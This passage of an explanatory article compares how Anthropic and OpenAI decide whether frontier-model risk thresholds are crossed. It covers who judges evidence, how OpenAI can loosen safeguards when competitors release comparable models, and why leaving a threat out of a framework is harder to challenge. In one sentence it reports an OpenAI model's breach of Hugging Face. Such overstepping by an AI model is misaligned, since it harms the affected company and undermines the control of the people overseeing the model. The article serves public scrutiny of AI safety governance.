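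A "strong argument" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if a report both covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as good evidence, and recommends that third parties eventually decide. OpenAI's leaders also make the final decision themselves, with advice from an internal safety group. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

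Measurable thresholds can change too. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, as long as OpenAI announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. Both the cyber threshold and another OpenAI model's breach of the AI company Hugging Face contributed to these decisions. Still, OpenAI delayed training while it was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed, a question that further tests could largely settle.

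Omission seems the worse of the two dangers, at least if a company publishes its thresholds and any changes to them. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's July wording with the earlier versions and argue that the company has made the threshold too hard to cross. If a framework omits a threat, they have no wording to compare or decision to challenge. In the document it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI disclosed that it had no settled method for assessing manipulation. It did not disclose this in the framework it had designed for itself.
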